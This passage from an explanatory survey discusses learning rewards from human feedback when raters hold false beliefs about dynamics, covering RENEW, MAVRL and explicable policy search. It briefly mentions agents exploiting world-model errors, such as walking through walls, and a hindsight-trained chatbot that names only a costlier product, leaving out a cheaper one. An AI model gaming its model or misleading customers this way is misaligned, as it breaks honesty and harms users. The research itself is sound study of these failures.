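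A rater with hindsight can still mark down a safe crossing as a near miss, and still doesn't see what would have happened under another choice. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 one also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 model and got the racks, so the outcome gave them no reason to complain.

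### Asking what is realistic

A designer can also ask raters about the dynamics directly instead of asking which behaviour is better. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses such questions to repair a world model, a learned model of the dynamics in which an agent can practise. Agents tend to exploit errors in these models, for example by walking through a wall that the model fails to treat as solid. A rater comparing a three-step route through the wall with a seven-step route around it may prefer the shorter one when asked which is better at the task, but should choose the longer one when asked which is more realistic.

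The learner scores each clip by how probable its transitions are under the world model, T̂:

ℓ = Σ log T̂(s′ | s, a), summing over the steps of the clip.

The probability that the rater picks clip 1 as more realistic is σ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂), which is the formula from Gong's PrefBias method without the rewards. The learner adjusts T̂ to make the rater's answers more probable.

In the experiments, a program that knew the true transitions answered the questions. A model trained from scratch needed around a million answers to become as accurate as one trained on 1,000 observed transitions. RENEW needs far fewer because it starts from a trained model and mostly asks about situations where several versions of that model make different predictions. On 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers to RENEW's questions raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for the same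 number of answers about randomly chosen situations. RENEW's questions also improved the model in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where random questions made it worse.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues plausibly argue that people easily spot gross errors such as objects passing through walls, but people did much worse with pendulums and knots. A rater who thinks a firm edge is slippery may pick a clip of a fall as the realistic one, and that choice would build the rater's false belief into the world model.

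The same weakness could be used to measure T_H. If the learner fits a separate model to the rater's answers, instead of using them to correct the agent's own model, the separate model should approximate what the rater believes. No one appears to have tried this with people, so it is only an inference from the formula. At the drinks machine, a rater could compare a clip in which button *a* makes tea with one in which it makes coffee. Their answer would show which drink they think the button makes, regardless of which they want.

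On the edge path, a rater could compare a clip of a fall with a clip of a safe crossing. If they think the chance of a fall is p, the formula predicts that they pick the fall with probability

p / (p + 1 − p) = p.

The share of answers that pick the fall would then estimate p, but getting within ten percentage points would take about 85 answers. Real raters may also pick the more likely clip every time, which shows only whether p is above one half. Asking raters to compare the fall with events of known probability would help. A rater who thinks the fall is more likely than rolling a six but less likely than a coin landing heads must put p between 17% and 50%.

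A designer would have to limit such questions to a few doubtful transitions. For PrefBias, Gong tried choosing the comparisons for which the true dynamics and the estimated belief predicted the most different preferences. This worked only slightly better than other ways of choosing, perhaps because those comparisons revealed more about the belief than about the reward. Asking about realism and preference separately would avoid having to balance learning the belief against learning the reward in each comparison.

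### Combining several kinds of feedback

Different kinds of feedback have different weaknesses, so combining them might limit the damage from any one. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, treat demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops as evidence about the same reward. Their learner approximates

P(R | all feedback) ∝ P(R) · P(demonstrations | R) · P(comparisons | R) · P(ratings | R) · P(stops | R).

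They simulated all the feedback in their experiments. They learned rewards in one environment, then changed its dynamics and trained new agents on the same rewards. On grids where moves became more random, agents trained on the combined reward lost less performance than agents trained on a reward from a single kind of feedback. In Lunar Lander, with stronger gravity and wind, agents trained on either the combined reward or a reward from demonstrations alone did better than a policy that imitated the demonstrations. These tests changed the environment after the feedback was given, so they don't show what happens when the person was wrong about the original environment.

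Baur and colleagues also corrupted the feedback itself, for example by making the comparisons almost random while the learner assumed they were reliable. On two grids, the combined reward kept at least 90% of its performance when they corrupted any one of the comparisons, ratings or stops. Rewards learned from the corrupted kind alone kept between 22% and 79%. Corrupting the demonstrations did much more damage. The combined reward then kept 38% on one grid and 50% on the other, even though the learner had only one demonstration on each. When they corrupted all four kinds, it kept 43% and 50%.

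A false belief is more like the last case, because it can affect every kind of feedback at once. Shaheen and colleagues found that belief affected comparisons, corrections and interventions. It may also be worse, since the corruption in Baur and colleagues' experiments was mostly random noise, while a rater who fears the edge pushes every kind of feedback in the same direction. Suppose a comparison, a correction and a stop each amount to one choice of the detour. With β = 1, each multiplies the odds that the edge penalty is 10 by about 55, so the three together multiply those odds by about 170,000.

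Combining feedback could help more if the learner also modelled T_H and some of the feedback depended less on T_H. A rater who gives a completed crossing top marks but always stops the agent near the edge probably fears a slip, since someone who disliked edges would mark down the crossing too. Baur and colleagues' learner interprets stops using values estimated from real transitions, so it would have to compute those values from T_H to draw this conclusion. Even then, a rater who judges decisions rather than outcomes might also mark down the crossing, and the ratings and stops would no longer disagree.

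### Acting as the person expects

If the false belief persists, the agent can give up some reward to behave as the person expects, which researchers call explicable planning. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, extended this idea to agents that learn by trial and error in environments with an element of chance. Their agent maximizes

expected return − λ · KL(agent's trajectories ‖ trajectories the person expects).

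KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and λ sets how much the person's expectations matter. To learn the expectations, the agent shows people pairs of clips and asks which one they expected more. From the answers, it estimates

u(s, a) = log T_H(s′ | s, a) + log π_H(a | s),

where π_H is the policy the person expects. The agent doesn't need to separate the two terms, which makes the problem much easier than joint inference. But it doesn't learn R_H either. Engineers have to supply the reward for the task.

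Gong's dissertation reports how this affected the agent's average return in four simulated navigation tasks, with a reward of 100 for the goal and −100 for a pit. In three of them, the return was between 0.9 and 1.9 points lower than that of an agent that ignored expectations. In the fourth, it was 2.3 points higher, presumably because the other agent hadn't learned the task perfectly. In that task, the person expected the agent to take a sandy road where it would have got stuck, and the agent took the icy road instead. When the sand only slowed the agent down, it took the sandy road as expected. Gong tuned λ by hand.

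The sleet-driving study compared how three agents responded when the car in front suddenly slowed down. The engineered reward came from participants' ratings of what matters in driving, such as keeping a safe distance. Fifteen new people, who knew about the sleet, rated the results.

| Agent learns from | What it does | Average rating (1–10) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Changes lane at once | 5.0 | 11.9 |
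| Expectations only | Brakes and gets dangerously close | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Both | Brakes, then changes lane | 7.6 | 11.0 |

Learning from both reduced return by 0.9 points, about 8%, but people liked the result best. The agent that learned only from expectations did what most people thought was safe, but it was the most likely to crash.

On the firm edge path, doing what the fearful rater expects loses 4 points per walk. If the rater expects a softmax policy with β = 1, Gong and Zhang's agent takes the detour as soon as λ is above about 0.12. If the edge really carries a one-in-three risk and the rater believes it is only 1%, crossing as expected would lose 32.7 points, but the agent crosses only if λ is above about 16. A fall would surprise this rater too, so the formula also counts against crossing. A large enough λ can still make the agent take a serious risk. *Safe Explicable Policy Search*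 (2025) therefore adds safety constraints, and notes that the agent may have to stay safe even while learning.

Instead of changing its behaviour, the agent can explain it. Researchers call both approaches model reconciliation, because the agent has to take account of the person's model as well as its own. The explanation can leave some of the person's wrong beliefs uncorrected. The rater who fears the edge only has to accept that the risk is below 3.6% for the edge path to look better than the detour. If that works, the agent collects the full 8 points and loses only the time the explanation takes. But the agent must know which belief to correct, and its own model of the terrain must be right.

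Acting as the rater expects causes another problem if the agent is still learning what the rater wants. An agent that always takes the detour never shows the rater a safe crossing, and under the matched-dynamics assumption it strengthens the false edge penalty each time the rater approves a detour.
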